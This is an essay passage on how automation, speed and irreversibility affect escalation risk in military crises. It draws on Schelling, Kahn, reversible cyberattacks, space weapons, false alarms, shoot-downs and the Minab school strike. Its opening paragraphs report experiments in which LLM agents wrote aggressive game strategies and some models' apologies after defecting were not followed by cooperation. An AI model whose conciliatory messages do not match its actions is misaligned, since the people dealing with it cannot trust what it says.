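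Mistakes still help aggressive strategies when more recent AI models write them. In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) had four models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI write aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for the same game. He then simulated populations that began with equal numbers of each type, in which successful types spread until one took over. The aggressive type took over in about 13 per cent of runs on average when every move went as intended, and in about 29 per cent when a tenth of moves went wrong. The share rose for all twelve combinations of model and prompt. Since chance alone would give each type a third of the wins, mistakes mostly removed cooperation's advantage rather than giving aggression a clear one.

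An apology from an AI system may not signal contrition either. In *From Apology to Action*, Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026) paired four models with copies of themselves, told them that one had just defected, and let them apologise and offer compensation before the next move. Mutual cooperation followed compensated apologies from GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but not those from Claude Opus 4.8 and Mistral Large 3. The experiment stopped after one further move, so it cannot show whether a feud would have ended later. The results suggest that an opponent should judge an automated system by its next action rather than its message.

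### A move that ends the game

Generosity and contrition can restore cooperation only if there is another round. Suppose the players can also make a move that ends the game, such as a missile strike that starts a war. If each exchange carries a 0.1 per cent chance that someone makes this move by mistake, the chance of getting through 1,000 exchanges without such a mistake is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. Forgiveness cannot raise this figure, because no round follows the mistake.

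If a gate stops nine in ten of these mistakes, the chance of getting through rises to about 90 per cent. To reach 95 per cent, the players would have to reduce the risk to about one in 19,500 per exchange.

The 37 per cent figure is the same whether the exchanges happen once a day for nearly three years or once a minute for 17 hours. As in the example of the human desk and the machine, a higher tempo adds risk when it fits more exchanges into the same crisis. In a ten-day crisis, the players have a 99 per cent chance of avoiding disaster with one exchange a day, but less than one chance in a million with one exchange a minute.

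Reversible moves can also lead to the irreversible one that ends the game. A close pass may end in a collision that kills sailors, and the more often ships harass each other, the more likely this becomes. Suppose that each player's move goes wrong 1 per cent of the time, and that 1 per cent of all hostile acts, deliberate or mistaken, kill someone and end the game. The table gives the chance that the game lasts 1,000 rounds, with and without a gate that prevents nine in ten of these deaths.

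| How both sides respond to defection | Without a gate | With a gate |
|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 0.06% | 40% |
| Tit-for-tat, forgiving one in three | 57% | 94% |
| Contrite tit-for-tat | 67% | 96% |

Forgiveness alone does better here than the gate alone. The gate makes each hostile act less risky, but the players keep retaliating and so keep taking the risk. Real navies are more patient than strict tit-for-tat players, so the top row is too pessimistic. Even so, automating reversible actions is safe only if the software also limits how it retaliates, and a rule based only on whether each action is reversible does not require this.

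### Pre-emption

A serious objection to gates is that an opponent can attack during the check. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling imagined a householder who goes downstairs with a gun to investigate a noise and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but either may shoot for fear that the other is about to. Schelling first published the analysis in a 1958 RAND Corporation paper, *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*.

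His two-by-two game can represent two countries that must each either keep a gate on attacks or drop it to strike at once. The first number in each cell is the row country's score.

| | Other country keeps its gate | Other country strikes at once |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the gate | 1, 1 | −0.5, 0.5 |
| Strike at once | 0.5, −0.5 | 0, 0 |

In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, defecting scores more whatever the opponent does. In this game, a country does better by matching its opponent, keeping its gate if the other keeps its own and striking if the other strikes. Two countries that trust each other can both wait, but either may strike if it becomes worried enough that the other will.

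Let r be the chance that the opponent attacks even though it would do better to wait, whether through error, irrationality or a motive the scores leave out. Let h be the gain from a successful surprise attack and c the loss from suffering one. Striking is worth (1 − r)h on average. Waiting is worth (1 − r) − rc. A country should therefore keep its gate if

(1 − r)(1 − h) > rc

Both countries keep their gates if this condition holds for each country. In Schelling's game, c equals h, so the condition reduces to r < 1 − h. With his numbers, each country can tolerate up to a 50 per cent chance that the other attacks. If h and c were both 0.9, each could tolerate only a 10 per cent chance. If a successful surprise attack were worth more than peace, neither country would keep its gate.

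Ellsberg (1960), in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, called the highest tolerable chance of attack the "critical risk". He assumed that a country that strikes gets the full benefit of surprise even if its opponent was about to attack. With Schelling's scores, this assumption lowers the critical risk from a half to a third. The critical risk therefore depends on whether a country thinks it can still strike first once it suspects an attack is coming.

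Schelling found that if both sides calculate correctly and know the basic risks, each side's fear of the other's fear does not build up and make an attack more likely, although he had expected it to. If those risks already give one side a reason to strike, both strike; otherwise, both wait.

The number of opportunities to attack matters if each adds its own risk. Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance of a mistaken attack at each turn. A country that can tolerate a total risk of 50 per cent can wait if its opponent has 34 turns left. With 35 turns left, the total risk exceeds 50 per cent, and the player with the first turn will strike immediately. Automated forces might have that many turns in a minute. If the total risk over the crisis stays the same, dividing it among more turns makes no difference.

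Fear reinforces itself when it changes how a country interprets warnings. A warning system can mistake a seagull for a bomber or a bomber for a seagull, and reducing one error usually increases the other. A nervous country will accept more false alarms to avoid missing an attack. That makes it more likely to attack by mistake, so its opponent may make its own system more sensitive too. In Schelling's model, both countries end up worse off than if they had agreed to make their systems less sensitive. The model therefore supports gates only if both sides keep them.

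### Forces that can wait and gates that others can see

A gate that delays action is safer if the opponent gains little by attacking during the delay. Schelling compares the problem to a gunfight in which whoever shoots first survives. If both gunfighters knew they would live long enough to shoot back accurately, neither would gain much by drawing first.

Suppose that country A has a 15 per cent chance of attacking by mistake in a crisis. For its opponent, country B, h and c are both 0.8, so B can tolerate a 20 per cent chance of attack and waits. A then adds a gate that lowers its chance of a mistaken attack to 2 per cent. If A's missiles are exposed during the check, B's gain from surprise might rise to 0.99. B can then tolerate only a 1.2 per cent chance of attack, which is below A's 2 per cent, so B strikes even though A is now much less likely to attack by mistake. If A's missiles are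 on submarines, B's gain might rise only to 0.82. B can then tolerate an 18 per cent chance and has far less reason to strike than before A added the gate.

Albert Wohlstetter's *The Delicate Balance of Terror* questioned the belief that two nuclear-armed countries automatically deter each other. Ellsberg, who drew on Wohlstetter's work, gave the example of placing unprotected intermediate-range missiles in Europe. These missiles would slightly reduce what the Soviet Union could gain by striking first, because it would have more weapons to destroy. But they would greatly increase what the United States could gain by striking first and make an American attack much worse for the Soviet Union. Both countries would then have more reason to strike early. Submarines and mobile or hardened missiles make waiting safer because they can survive an attack.

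A larger force is also harder to destroy. If each attacking missile has a 50 per cent chance of destroying its target, an enemy needs just over 200 missiles to reduce a force of 200 to fewer than 100 survivors. It needs more than 800 to reduce a force of 400 to that level, and more than 2,400 for a force of 800. By this calculation, larger arsenals can leave more time to check an alarm, though they also make a failure more destructive. States with small or vulnerable forces have less time to wait, which is consistent with Horowitz's suggestion that they are more likely to accept the risks of machine speed.

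An opponent also needs to know that the gate exists. Schelling pointed out that it is hard to observe how long a country will wait before deciding that a warning is real. An inspector can see a radar but not the standing orders for interpreting its signals. The problem is probably worse with software, because an operator could demonstrate a ten-minute delay and delete it later the same day.

Physical barriers that slow an attack are easier for an opponent to check. A government could store warheads away from their missiles or keep its submarines far from an opponent's coast, and the opponent could see preparations to reverse either step. But the opponent would also learn how much time it would have for an attack of its own, so the government would need forces that can survive that long.

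A country can gain by making its own surprise attack slower. Suppose B has a 30 per cent chance of attacking by mistake, and h and c are both 0.8 for A. A can tolerate only 20 per cent, so it will strike, and B will strike too because it foresees this. If A visibly slows its own attack so that its h falls to 0.3, it can tolerate about 47 per cent and no longer has a reason to strike. If B also has enough reason to wait, both do better. Schelling compares the countries to distrustful business partners who each keep a padlock on a shared vault. If one can't afford a padlock, the other should buy it, because otherwise they can't do business. In *Reciprocal measures for arms stabilization*, he argues more generally that cooperating with potential enemies can improve a country's own military position.

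### Threats that nobody can recall

Gates also make it easier to back down, which can weaken a threat. A government's threat of nuclear war over a small dispute is hard to believe, because carrying it out would destroy that government too. Schelling's answer was a "threat that leaves something to chance". The government creates a risk of war that it cannot fully control, instead of saying that it will choose war, and leaves the opponent to end that risk by giving way.

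Schelling compares the opponents to two people in a rowing boat. If one threatens to drown them both unless the other rows, the other will not believe the threat. Rocking the boat is more persuasive because it might capsize by accident. In a purer version, a government sets up a device that has a fixed chance each day of starting a war and that nobody can switch off until the opponent complies. Schelling suggests that a more automatic device may be less risky, since the opponent has less reason to hold out and see whether the government will back down. If officials could cancel the war at the last moment, the opponent would again have more reason to hold out.

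The political scientist Robert Powell developed this idea into formal models in the 1980s. In these models, two states in a crisis take turns choosing whether to give way or raise the risk of war, and each is unsure how much risk the other will accept. A state's resolve is the largest risk it would run before giving way. If winning the dispute is worth 1, giving way is worth 0 and war is worth −99, that limit is a 1 per cent chance of war. An opponent who knows that a gate will stop almost every mistaken launch faces less risk at each step and can hold out for longer.

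This is a good argument for threats that are hard to recall, but not for fast ones. If Schelling's box had a 0.1 per cent chance of starting a war each day, an opponent willing to accept a 1 per cent risk of war would have about ten days to comply. If it had the same chance each minute, the opponent would have about ten minutes. A government that was always going to comply, but needed a day to decide, would face a 76 per cent chance of war before it could do so. The box must also detect compliance, and a faulty sensor could start a war after the opponent had given way.

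Officials can also spend weeks checking the evidence and the wording of a threat before they make it impossible to withdraw. This keeps the commitment credible but does nothing about later mistakes. The models assume that the opponent understands the automated device and believes in it, so survey experiments are needed to test whether an automated nuclear threat is in fact more persuasive.

A threat that leaves something to chance does not need an irrevocable weapon. Schelling thought that governments already have imperfect control in a crisis, because they act on incomplete evidence, delegate decisions and depend on who happens to be in the room. The United States could still bring home the troops it sent to Lebanon in 1958, but Schelling thought that sending them worked because it carried a risk of wider war, which the communist side could reduce or increase by its response.

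## Escalation ladders and the steps that cannot be taken back

The best-known escalation ladder comes from *On Escalation* (1965), in which the American nuclear strategist Herman Kahn described 44 rungs between a political dispute and all-out nuclear war. It is an obvious starting point for a list of irreversible actions.

### Kahn's 44 rungs

Kahn sorted the rungs into seven groups, and Baloogan Campaign Wiki's *Kahn's Escalation Ladder* reproduces his descriptions. Rungs 1 to 3 are gestures and formal declarations. Traditional crises (4 to 9) include shows of force and harassment. In intense crises (10 to 20), people start to believe nuclear war could really happen. The higher groups are limited nuclear use (21 to 25), limited attacks on the opponent's homeland (26 to 31), large wars aimed mainly at military forces (32 to 38) and wars against civilians (39 to 44). On the top rung, "spasm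 war", a country fires everything it has. The historian Lawrence Freedman, quoted in Prospect's *Imagining Armageddon*, counts almost thirty ways of using nuclear weapons after their first use at rung 15.

Six thresholds separate the groups, according to *On War and Violence* (1965), The Harvard Crimson's review of the book. Kahn cared most about the line between using and not using nuclear weapons, which the Pentagon official Alain Enthoven had called a firebreak. In passages collected by the Hudson Institute, Kahn argued that no other line is as clear or as easy to define once a war has started. He thought two or three nuclear uses would weaken this line, and uncontrolled escalation was more likely after the second or third use than after the first.

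Kahn also doubted that governments could often restore a convention once they had broken it. Crossing a firebreak can therefore do permanent harm even if the attack does little damage. Rung 26, for example, is a nuclear explosion on an empty desert or mountain top in the opponent's homeland. It might kill nobody, but later governments would find it easier to consider using nuclear weapons.

Kahn wrote that many paths lead from a low-level crisis to all-out war and that no country has to follow any of them, so his ladder was not a prediction. Arms Control Wonk (2009) objects that Cold War writing on escalation relied heavily on rational choice, which might be scarce after a nuclear attack. Peczeli (2025) argues that firebreaks are now diminishing and that Cold War models were mostly vertical. Kahn's ladder did include a sideways move at rung 13, retaliation in a different theatre.

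### Climbing back down

The table classifies ten of Kahn's rungs by whether anyone can reverse them. The times are rough estimates, not Kahn's.

| Rung | Step | Who can reverse it | How fast | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Formal declaration | The government that made it | Hours | Lost credibility |
| 6 | Significant mobilisation | The government that ordered it | Days to weeks | The opponent's own mobilisation |
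| 8 | Harassing acts of violence | Nobody, if someone dies | Never | Deaths |
| 10 | Breaking off diplomatic relations | Both governments together | Months to years | Distrust |
| 11 | Nuclear forces on full alert | The government that ordered it | Minutes to hours | The opponent's own alert |
| 12 | Large conventional war | Nobody, though both sides can stop fighting | Never | Deaths and destruction |
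| 15 | One or a few nuclear weapons used, perhaps by accident | Nobody | Never | Deaths and a weaker firebreak |
| 20 | Worldwide blockade | The blockading government | Days | Lost trade |
| 25 | Evacuation of 70 per cent of city dwellers | The evacuating government | Days to weeks | Economic losses and fear |
| 26 | Nuclear explosion on empty land in the opponent's homeland | Nobody | Never | Fallout and a broken convention |

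Requiring extra approval for every step above a chosen rung would slow some reversible steps and miss deadly ones below it. Rung 30, a nearly complete evacuation of cities, is one step above attacks on the population, yet a government can tell evacuees to go home. The opponent may still see the evacuation as preparation for a first strike, because retaliation would kill fewer people if the cities were empty.

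A government that takes a step can't always reverse it alone. Kahn observed that one aggressive side can start a quarrel, but it usually takes both sides to end it. Apologies are also hard to believe at rung 15, because it covers both an accidental nuclear launch and a deliberate one that a government passes off as an accident.

### Four kinds of irreversibility

An action is physically irreversible if it kills people or destroys something irreplaceable. This is the easiest kind of irreversibility to recognise, and planners can often do so from the weapon and the target.

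Informational irreversibility comes from what an action reveals. The World's *Ladder theory, part II* (2022) describes how Stuxnet, a computer worm, broke Iranian centrifuges by making them spin faster. After security researchers discovered it in 2010, anyone could study its code, and Microsoft fixed the Windows flaws it had exploited. Even if its makers had deleted every copy they controlled, it would not have become secret again. A secret weapon can also become useless if the opponent happens to fix the flaw it relies on, which gives its owner a reason to use it early.

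Public commitments make steps politically irreversible. Rung 4 of Kahn's ladder includes "bridge-burning" acts, which deliberately raise the stakes to make it harder for the opponent to believe that a country will back down. A leader can easily withdraw a threat but may lose office or credibility as a result, so any check has to come before the leader makes the threat publicly.

An action is perceptually irreversible if it permanently changes how the opponent sees the country that took it. *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield*, a 2020 article, gives the example of a state that finds an intruder in its military networks during a crisis. The intruder may only be collecting intelligence, but the victim could mistake this for preparation for an attack and strike first. If the intruder removed the spying software, the victim would still be suspicious and might see the removal as an attempt to hide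 evidence. The correction window in this case closes when the victim discovers the intrusion, even if nothing has been damaged.

A gate that checks only for physical damage would let through an intrusion, a threat, or a harmless demonstration of a secret weapon. But if planners gated every action that might change an opponent's mind, few actions would be left to run at machine speed.

### The mobilisations of 1914

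Governments in 1914 could in principle reverse a mobilisation by sending their reservists home. Tsar Nicholas II of Russia approved general mobilisation on 29 July, withdrew the order that evening after a telegram from Kaiser Wilhelm II of Germany, and approved it again the next day. His advisers had warned him that mobilising only against Austria-Hungary would disrupt a later mobilisation against Germany. On 31 July Germany gave Russia twelve hours to stop mobilising, and on 1 August it declared war on Russia.

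Mobilisation was much harder to reverse in Germany than in Russia. Russian troops could mobilise and wait behind their border. The German plan depended on defeating France before Russia was ready, and required troops to seize railways in Luxembourg and attack the Belgian fortress city of Liège within days. Each day that Russia continued to mobilise left Germany less time to defeat France.

On 1 August 1914 the Kaiser received a report suggesting that Britain might keep France out of the war, and he told his chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, to send the whole army east. Moltke replied that nobody could improvise the deployment of a million men. The Kaiser ordered a halt at the Luxembourg border, but a small German party had already crossed it, and a second party was sent to bring it back. The report turned out to be based on a misunderstanding, and the invasion went ahead.

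Barbara Tuchman's history *The Guns of August* (1962) relates that General von Staab, head of the German army's railway division, was so offended by Moltke's claim that the armies could not be turned east that he wrote a book to refute it. He calculated that he could have moved four of the seven armies east by 15 August. Mobilisation was reversible in principle, but even by his calculation the reversal would have taken two weeks, and the government had perhaps a day or two.

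The historian Marc Trachtenberg disputes the idea that railway timetables trapped the governments of 1914. He argues that their leaders understood that general mobilisation meant war and chose it anyway. If he is right, 1914 is weak evidence that machinery can cause an accidental war. It still shows how a list of reversible actions can mislead, because a government could formally cancel mobilisation, but its opponent treated it as a decision to fight. It also shows that the time to decide can be too short even without fast machines, since these armies moved by train.

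### Jamming a satellite and destroying one

Analysts of space weapons distinguish between temporary and permanent damage. *Space Threat Assessment 2023*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, divides the weapons into kinetic physical, non-kinetic physical, electronic and cyber. A jammer, which is an electronic weapon, transmits noise on the same frequency as a satellite signal so that receivers cannot pick the signal out. Reception returns when the operator switches the jammer off. GPS receivers are especially easy to jam because many have antennas that accept signals from all directions, according to The Aerospace Corporation.

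Dazzling means shining a laser at an imaging satellite so that its sensor cannot image the ground. The effect ends when the beam moves away, but a stronger beam can burn the sensor permanently. The attacker may not know exactly how much light the sensor can withstand, and cannot inspect it afterwards.

Destroying a satellite with a missile is irreversible for everyone who uses the same orbits, because the attacker could pay for the satellite but could not collect the debris. Secure World Foundation's *Global Counterspace Capabilities* (2026) counts 6,904 catalogued pieces of debris from weapons tests by the United States, Russia, China and India, of which 2,773, or about 40 per cent, are still in orbit.

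Some weapons can do either reversible or irreversible damage. CSIS's *Counterspace Weapons 101* describes satellites that approach a target in orbit and either explode beside it or grab it with a robotic arm. The attacker can call off the approach until the last moment. The target's owner sees the same approach in both cases and has to decide how to respond before knowing which it is.

Reversible attacks in space seem to cause little escalation. According to SpaceNews, CSIS found that jamming, cyberattacks and spoofing (sending false signals) had become commonplace and rarely led to retaliation. This is some of the best real-world evidence that reversible attacks are less likely to escalate than destructive ones, but it includes no destructive attacks for comparison. Countries have tested destructive weapons on their own satellites, and none is known to have destroyed an opponent's. Much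 of the jamming also happens in wars where both sides are already killing people, so losing a signal gives them little additional reason to escalate.

The risk also depends on what the satellite is for. Losing GPS for three minutes may make a driver miss a turning, but losing missile-warning satellites for three minutes during a nuclear crisis may lead a country's officers to conclude that an attack has begun, as NORAD was prepared to do when a sensor failed without explanation. The jammer's operator can restore the signal but may not be able to stop the alert in time.

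### Cyberattacks that the attacker can undo

Most cyberattacks leave the victim to do the repairs. A victim with good backups can restore wiped files, but nobody can restore a wrecked turbine with software. Rowe (2010), in *Towards Reversible Cyberattacks*, proposed attacks that the attacker could undo more quickly than the victim could. Neil Rowe, a computer scientist at the US Naval Postgraduate School, described four methods:

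- Encrypt the victim's programs or data and keep the key.
- Scramble them in a recorded way, for example by swapping blocks of code and adding 13 to each byte, then reverse the steps later.
- Intercept the victim's data, store it and deliver it after the fighting.
- Show false error messages so that the victim believes a working system is broken, then reveal the trick.

Rowe recognised that such attacks could still do permanent harm. If a computer controls a hospital patient's respirator, the patient can die before anyone supplies the decryption key. False error messages can leave people distrusting their computers for years. The victim's ordinary defensive reactions can also prevent repair. It may disconnect its network, which locks out the attacker who was going to undo the damage, or load the wrong backup, which makes the scrambled files unrecoverable.

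The attacker also needs a reliable way to stop. During Russia's invasion of Georgia in 2008, attackers flooded Georgian government and news websites with traffic. The sites were fairly easy to repair, but Rowe thinks the attacks would probably have continued for quite a while if Georgia had surrendered midway, because the attackers had coordinated them in advance rather than as they went along.

Rowe suggests that an attacker should sign its attack cryptographically, so that the victim knows who can undo it. A neutral body such as the United Nations could hold the key needed to undo the attack. If two countries had attacked each other, that body could repair their systems in alternating stages so that neither gained much of an advantage. This arrangement would help most in a declared conflict, but many governments use cyberattacks because they can deny them.

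Without such an arrangement, the victim can't easily tell a reversible attack from a permanent one. In 2017 a malicious program called NotPetya spread from Ukraine to companies around the world. It encrypted files and demanded payment like ordinary ransomware, but its makers had no means of restoring the files. An attacker who did have a key could prove it by decrypting a few files on request, if the two sides were still talking and had time.

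### Whether reversible attacks are safer

Governments may attack more often if their attacks do less damage. Rowe raises this objection himself and answers that attackers would still risk sanctions, outrage and retaliation. Whether reversible attacks are safer overall depends on how often governments use them and how often victims misread them.

Suppose a victim escalates after 10 per cent of irreversible attacks but only 0.1 per cent of attacks it knows to be reversible. If one victim in ten mistakes a reversible attack for an irreversible one, each reversible attack has about a 1.1 per cent chance of causing escalation, and more than nine-tenths of that risk comes from the mistaken victims. Ten reversible attacks are then more likely to cause escalation than one irreversible attack, and a hundred have a 67 per cent chance of causing it at least once. If only one victim in a hundred made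 the mistake, it would take 53 reversible attacks to exceed the risk of one irreversible attack, but an automated system could carry out that many in minutes.

The claim also assumes that victims respond mainly to lasting harm. The political scientists Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider tested a related idea in a survey of almost 1,100 Americans, described in Good Authority. Each person read about an attack on US infrastructure. In *Cyber and Cross-Domain Deterrence*, Schneider (2018) describes nine versions of an attack on a power plant, which combine a cyber, conventional or nuclear attack with economic damage, deaths or nuclear fallout.

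When the attack killed thousands of people, 42 per cent of respondents supported retaliatory airstrikes if it was a cyberattack, 55 per cent if it was conventional and 62 per cent if it was nuclear. The deaths were equally irreversible in all three cases, so the means of attack affected support for airstrikes independently of the harm. Respondents seem to have treated the gap between cyber and physical attacks as a kind of firebreak.

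If the nine groups were equal in size, each had about 120 people, so each percentage has a margin of error of roughly nine points either way. Respondents may also have found it hard to imagine a cyberattack that kills thousands, as Kreps and Schneider acknowledge. No version described an attack that the attacker then reversed, so the survey does not measure the effect of reversal itself.

The amount of harm still matters. The World describes another survey experiment, by Marcelo Leal and Paul Musgrave, in which Americans' preferred response to a cyberattack depended heavily on the damage and who was responsible. *Responding to Uncertainty* notes that people react similarly to cyber and conventional terrorism, which makes a difference in fear a weaker explanation for Kreps and Schneider's results. It instead examines whether support for retaliation depends on whether an attack is covert.

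Evidence from calm periods may not apply in a crisis. Studies cited in *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* find little correlation between cyberattacks and escalation. But the Atlantic Council's *What do we know about cyber operations during militarized crises?* notes that two nuclear-armed peers have never used cyber operations against each other in a military crisis. Healey and Jervis (2020) argue that a cyberattack can release pressure in peacetime by taking the place of military force, but that the same capability can encourage a surprise attack when war seems close.

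### What turns speed into risk

Paul Scharre, a defence analyst at the Center for a New American Security, uses the term "flash war" for a conflict that automated systems start or widen before people can intervene. The name comes from flash crashes, in which trading programs drive prices down within minutes.

*Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (Altmann and Sauer, 2017) describes how a crisis might escalate by mistake when two swarms of armed drones are deployed close together. Each swarm has to react to signs of an attack within a split second or risk destruction. If one mistakes a glint of sunlight for a rocket flame and fires, the other fires back. Neither side could have tested how the swarms would interact, because each would need the other's software. No authority can suspend a war the way a stock exchange can suspend trading after a crash. Altmann and Sauer add that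 the danger largely disappears if only one side has such weapons.

In 2011, two booksellers' pricing programs reacted to each other until an out-of-print biology textbook cost $23.7 million on Amazon. One seller eventually noticed and corrected the price before anyone bought the book, so this runaway interaction did no harm. The programs changed their prices only about once a day, so the problem was a lack of supervision more than speed. The case fits the proposition that errors rarely cause serious trouble when people undo them in time.

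A common objection to the idea of flash war is that weapons take time to arrive, however fast the decision to fire them. Suppose people need ten minutes to decide on a response and software needs one second.

| Response | Travel time | Total with people deciding | Total with software deciding | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intercontinental missile | 30 minutes | 40 minutes | 30 minutes | 1.3 times |
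| Subsonic anti-ship missile fired from 100 km | 6 minutes | 16 minutes | 6 minutes | 2.7 times |
| Armed drone 500 metres away | 10 seconds | About 10 minutes | 11 seconds | 55 times |
| Jamming, or a cyberattack already in place | Almost none | 10 minutes | 1 second | 600 times |

Automating the decision hardly speeds up an exchange of intercontinental missiles. Altmann and Sauer write that flight times of ten minutes to several hours gave people time for the double checks that exposed Cold War false alarms.

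Automation makes the greatest difference in jamming and cyberattacks, which are often reversible, and in close-range drone combat, which is lethal. The design rule would let software handle most jamming and cyberattacks but require approval for drone attacks. But a swarm that waits ten minutes for approval may be destroyed in that time, so the rule is hardest to follow where flash war is most plausible. Keeping opposing swarms further apart would allow more time for approval without slowing either side's software.

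Governments may choose which decisions to delegate to machines based on how fast they must be made, not on whether they can be reversed. Bob Work, then US deputy defence secretary, said in 2016 that the United States would delegate authority to machines only for things faster than human reactions, "like cyber or electronic warfare". He conceded that a rival more willing to delegate might force the United States to reconsider.

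Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who has written about this since *When Speed Kills* (2019), treats speed and the loss of human control as separate dangers. GovAI's *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills* summarises a talk in which he examined how each might affect deterrence and escalation. Either can occur without the other, since officers might approve every shot in a very fast battle, and a slow system might run with nobody watching, as with the textbook.

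In his 2026 article, Horowitz describes how speed can raise nuclear risk before anyone makes a mistake. A government that fears losing a conventional war too quickly to decide whether to use nuclear weapons may adopt launch-on-warning or give commanders advance permission to fire. Either policy removes checks and makes a later error more likely to last. This partly supports the proposition that speed raises risk through lasting errors. But placing checks on a government's own irreversible actions does not address the cause, which is its fear of how fast the opponent can win.

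Horowitz thinks that more vulnerable nuclear powers, such as North Korea and perhaps Pakistan, might find automation more tempting than the United States would. He also gives reasons to doubt this: military planners already allow for rapid conventional defeat, leaders dislike giving up control of nuclear weapons, and software that detects launches sooner could give leaders more time to think. He acknowledges that there is little evidence so far about how armed forces will use AI in nuclear systems. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, report that nuclear applications are a lower priority at the Pentagon than planning, intelligence analysis and other operations.

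The slow flight of nuclear missiles gives only partial protection against fast exchanges elsewhere. If automated cyber defences struck back at an intruder and disabled a network that also carried nuclear orders, the country that relied on the network might mistake this for the start of a first strike and launch its own missiles.

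## False alarms, mistaken shoot-downs and recalled forces

No government has launched nuclear missiles because of a false warning, but armed forces have several times started preparing to launch them. They have also shot down airliners and friendly aircraft, and bombed a school, after mistaking them for something else.

### Four false alarms

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD and other American command posts showed a large Soviet missile attack. Data from a training exercise had got into the live warning computers. Officers put missile crews on higher alert and at least ten fighters took off. The president's airborne command post also took off, without the president on board. Within about six minutes, officers had checked with the satellite and radar stations, which had detected nothing, and they called off the alert.

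The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to President Carter five days later to complain about the danger. The 1979 alert tests the claim that errors undone in time rarely escalate better than most near misses do, because the opponent learned of the error and only protested. But Brezhnev probably learned about it from news reports after the planes had landed. The case doesn't show how Soviet officers would have reacted if they had seen the alert as it happened.

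In June 1980, officers cancelled a false alarm in just over three minutes, but it recurred three days later because technicians had not yet found the failed chip. Both times, the steps already taken, such as sending bomber crews to start their engines, were easy to reverse.

On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported the launch of one American missile and then four more. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had misled its sensors. The false alarm came at a bad time, less than four weeks after a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people aboard. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, had a few minutes to judge the warning. Keating writes that Petrov chose not to alert his superiors, but Petrov himself said he telephoned them and reported a false alarm. He distrusted the new system, thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, and had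 no confirmation from ground radar. He could not be certain until about twenty minutes later, when nothing had landed. Officers above Petrov would also have had to believe the warning before anyone launched, so the popular view that he alone saved the world is probably an exaggeration.

On 25 January 1995 Russian radar operators detected a rocket off the coast of Norway that looked like a missile from an American submarine. The rocket was carrying instruments to study the northern lights. The alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin, whose aides activated the briefcase he would have used to authorise a nuclear launch. A submarine missile could have reached Russia in ten to fifteen minutes, but within that time operators could see that the rocket was heading away from Russia. Norway had told the Russian government about the launch weeks earlier, but nobody had passed the message to the radar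 crews. Analysts still disagree about how seriously Russian commanders took the alarm.

### Four shoot-downs

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. The ship's crew identified the airliner as an F-14 fighter. The captain decided to fire about three minutes and forty seconds after learning of a possible threat. In that time the crew broadcast several warnings, most on a military frequency that the airliner could not receive. The ship's computers recorded the plane climbing, but sailors told the captain it was descending towards them. Two missiles brought it down, killing all 290 people on board. According to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), investigators later blamed human error by overwhelmed personnel.

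The captain's approval and the radio warnings were both checks on the decision to fire. The warnings failed because the plane's silence seemed to confirm that it was hostile, although its pilots probably did not know the ship was calling them. The captain's approval failed because he relied on what his crew told him.

In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, the software of an American Patriot air-defence battery classified a returning British Tornado jet as an anti-radar missile. The jet's identification signal wasn't working, and the battery had poor communications with other units that might have recognised it. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both airmen.

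Another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April 2003 and killed its pilot. Paul Scharre describes in *Army of None* (2018) how the unit's commander saw what looked like an incoming missile and ordered the crew to ready the launchers. That step should have been reversible, but the system was in automatic mode and fired as soon as the launchers were ready.

The Patriot crews also encountered far more friendly aircraft than enemy missiles. The Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, counted about 41,000 coalition flights during the Patriot deployment and nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that the batteries engaged. If the software had misclassified one flight in 10,000 as a missile, it would have produced about four false targets, nearly half the number of real ones.

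Ukraine International Airlines flight 752 took off from Tehran on 8 January 2020, a few hours after Iran had fired missiles at American forces in Iraq. Iranian air-defence crews were expecting a counter-attack, but the authorities had not closed the airspace. According to Iran's final report, the crew of one mobile launcher had not realigned its direction system after moving it, so the departing airliner seemed to be approaching. The operator needed permission to fire, but his message to the command centre did not get through. He fired anyway, less than a minute after detecting the plane, and then fired a second missile. All 176 people on board died.

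Iran therefore required a second approval before an irreversible action, as the design rule recommends. But the launcher could fire without that approval, so the requirement worked only if an operator who believed he was under attack chose to wait when nobody answered his request.

### The school in Minab

The mistake that led to the strike on the Shajareh Tayyebeh school in Minab was years old. Калинин (2026), in *Провал разведки и технологий*, an account of a Bloomberg investigation, reports that satellite images had for almost ten years shown walls and entrances separating the school from a neighbouring Revolutionary Guard base. An American intelligence analyst noticed the change in 2019 and recorded it in a system not connected to the main military database. Planners used the main database, which still listed the site as military.

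Three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's software for developing targets also displayed repeated alerts to re-verify old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Cohen's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* reports that senior commanders bypassed these alerts for "expediency" in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war.

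On the morning of 28 February 2026, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the school and the area next to it. A teacher who survived said the second came less than a minute after the first. Airwars (2026), a group that investigates civilian casualties, has identified 157 of the dead by name, including 123 children aged 13 or younger. Minab's prosecutor put the total at 156. Half an hour or less before the strike, the school had announced that it was closing, and many parents had not yet arrived. A delay of an hour or two might have saved many of the children even if nobody had corrected the database.

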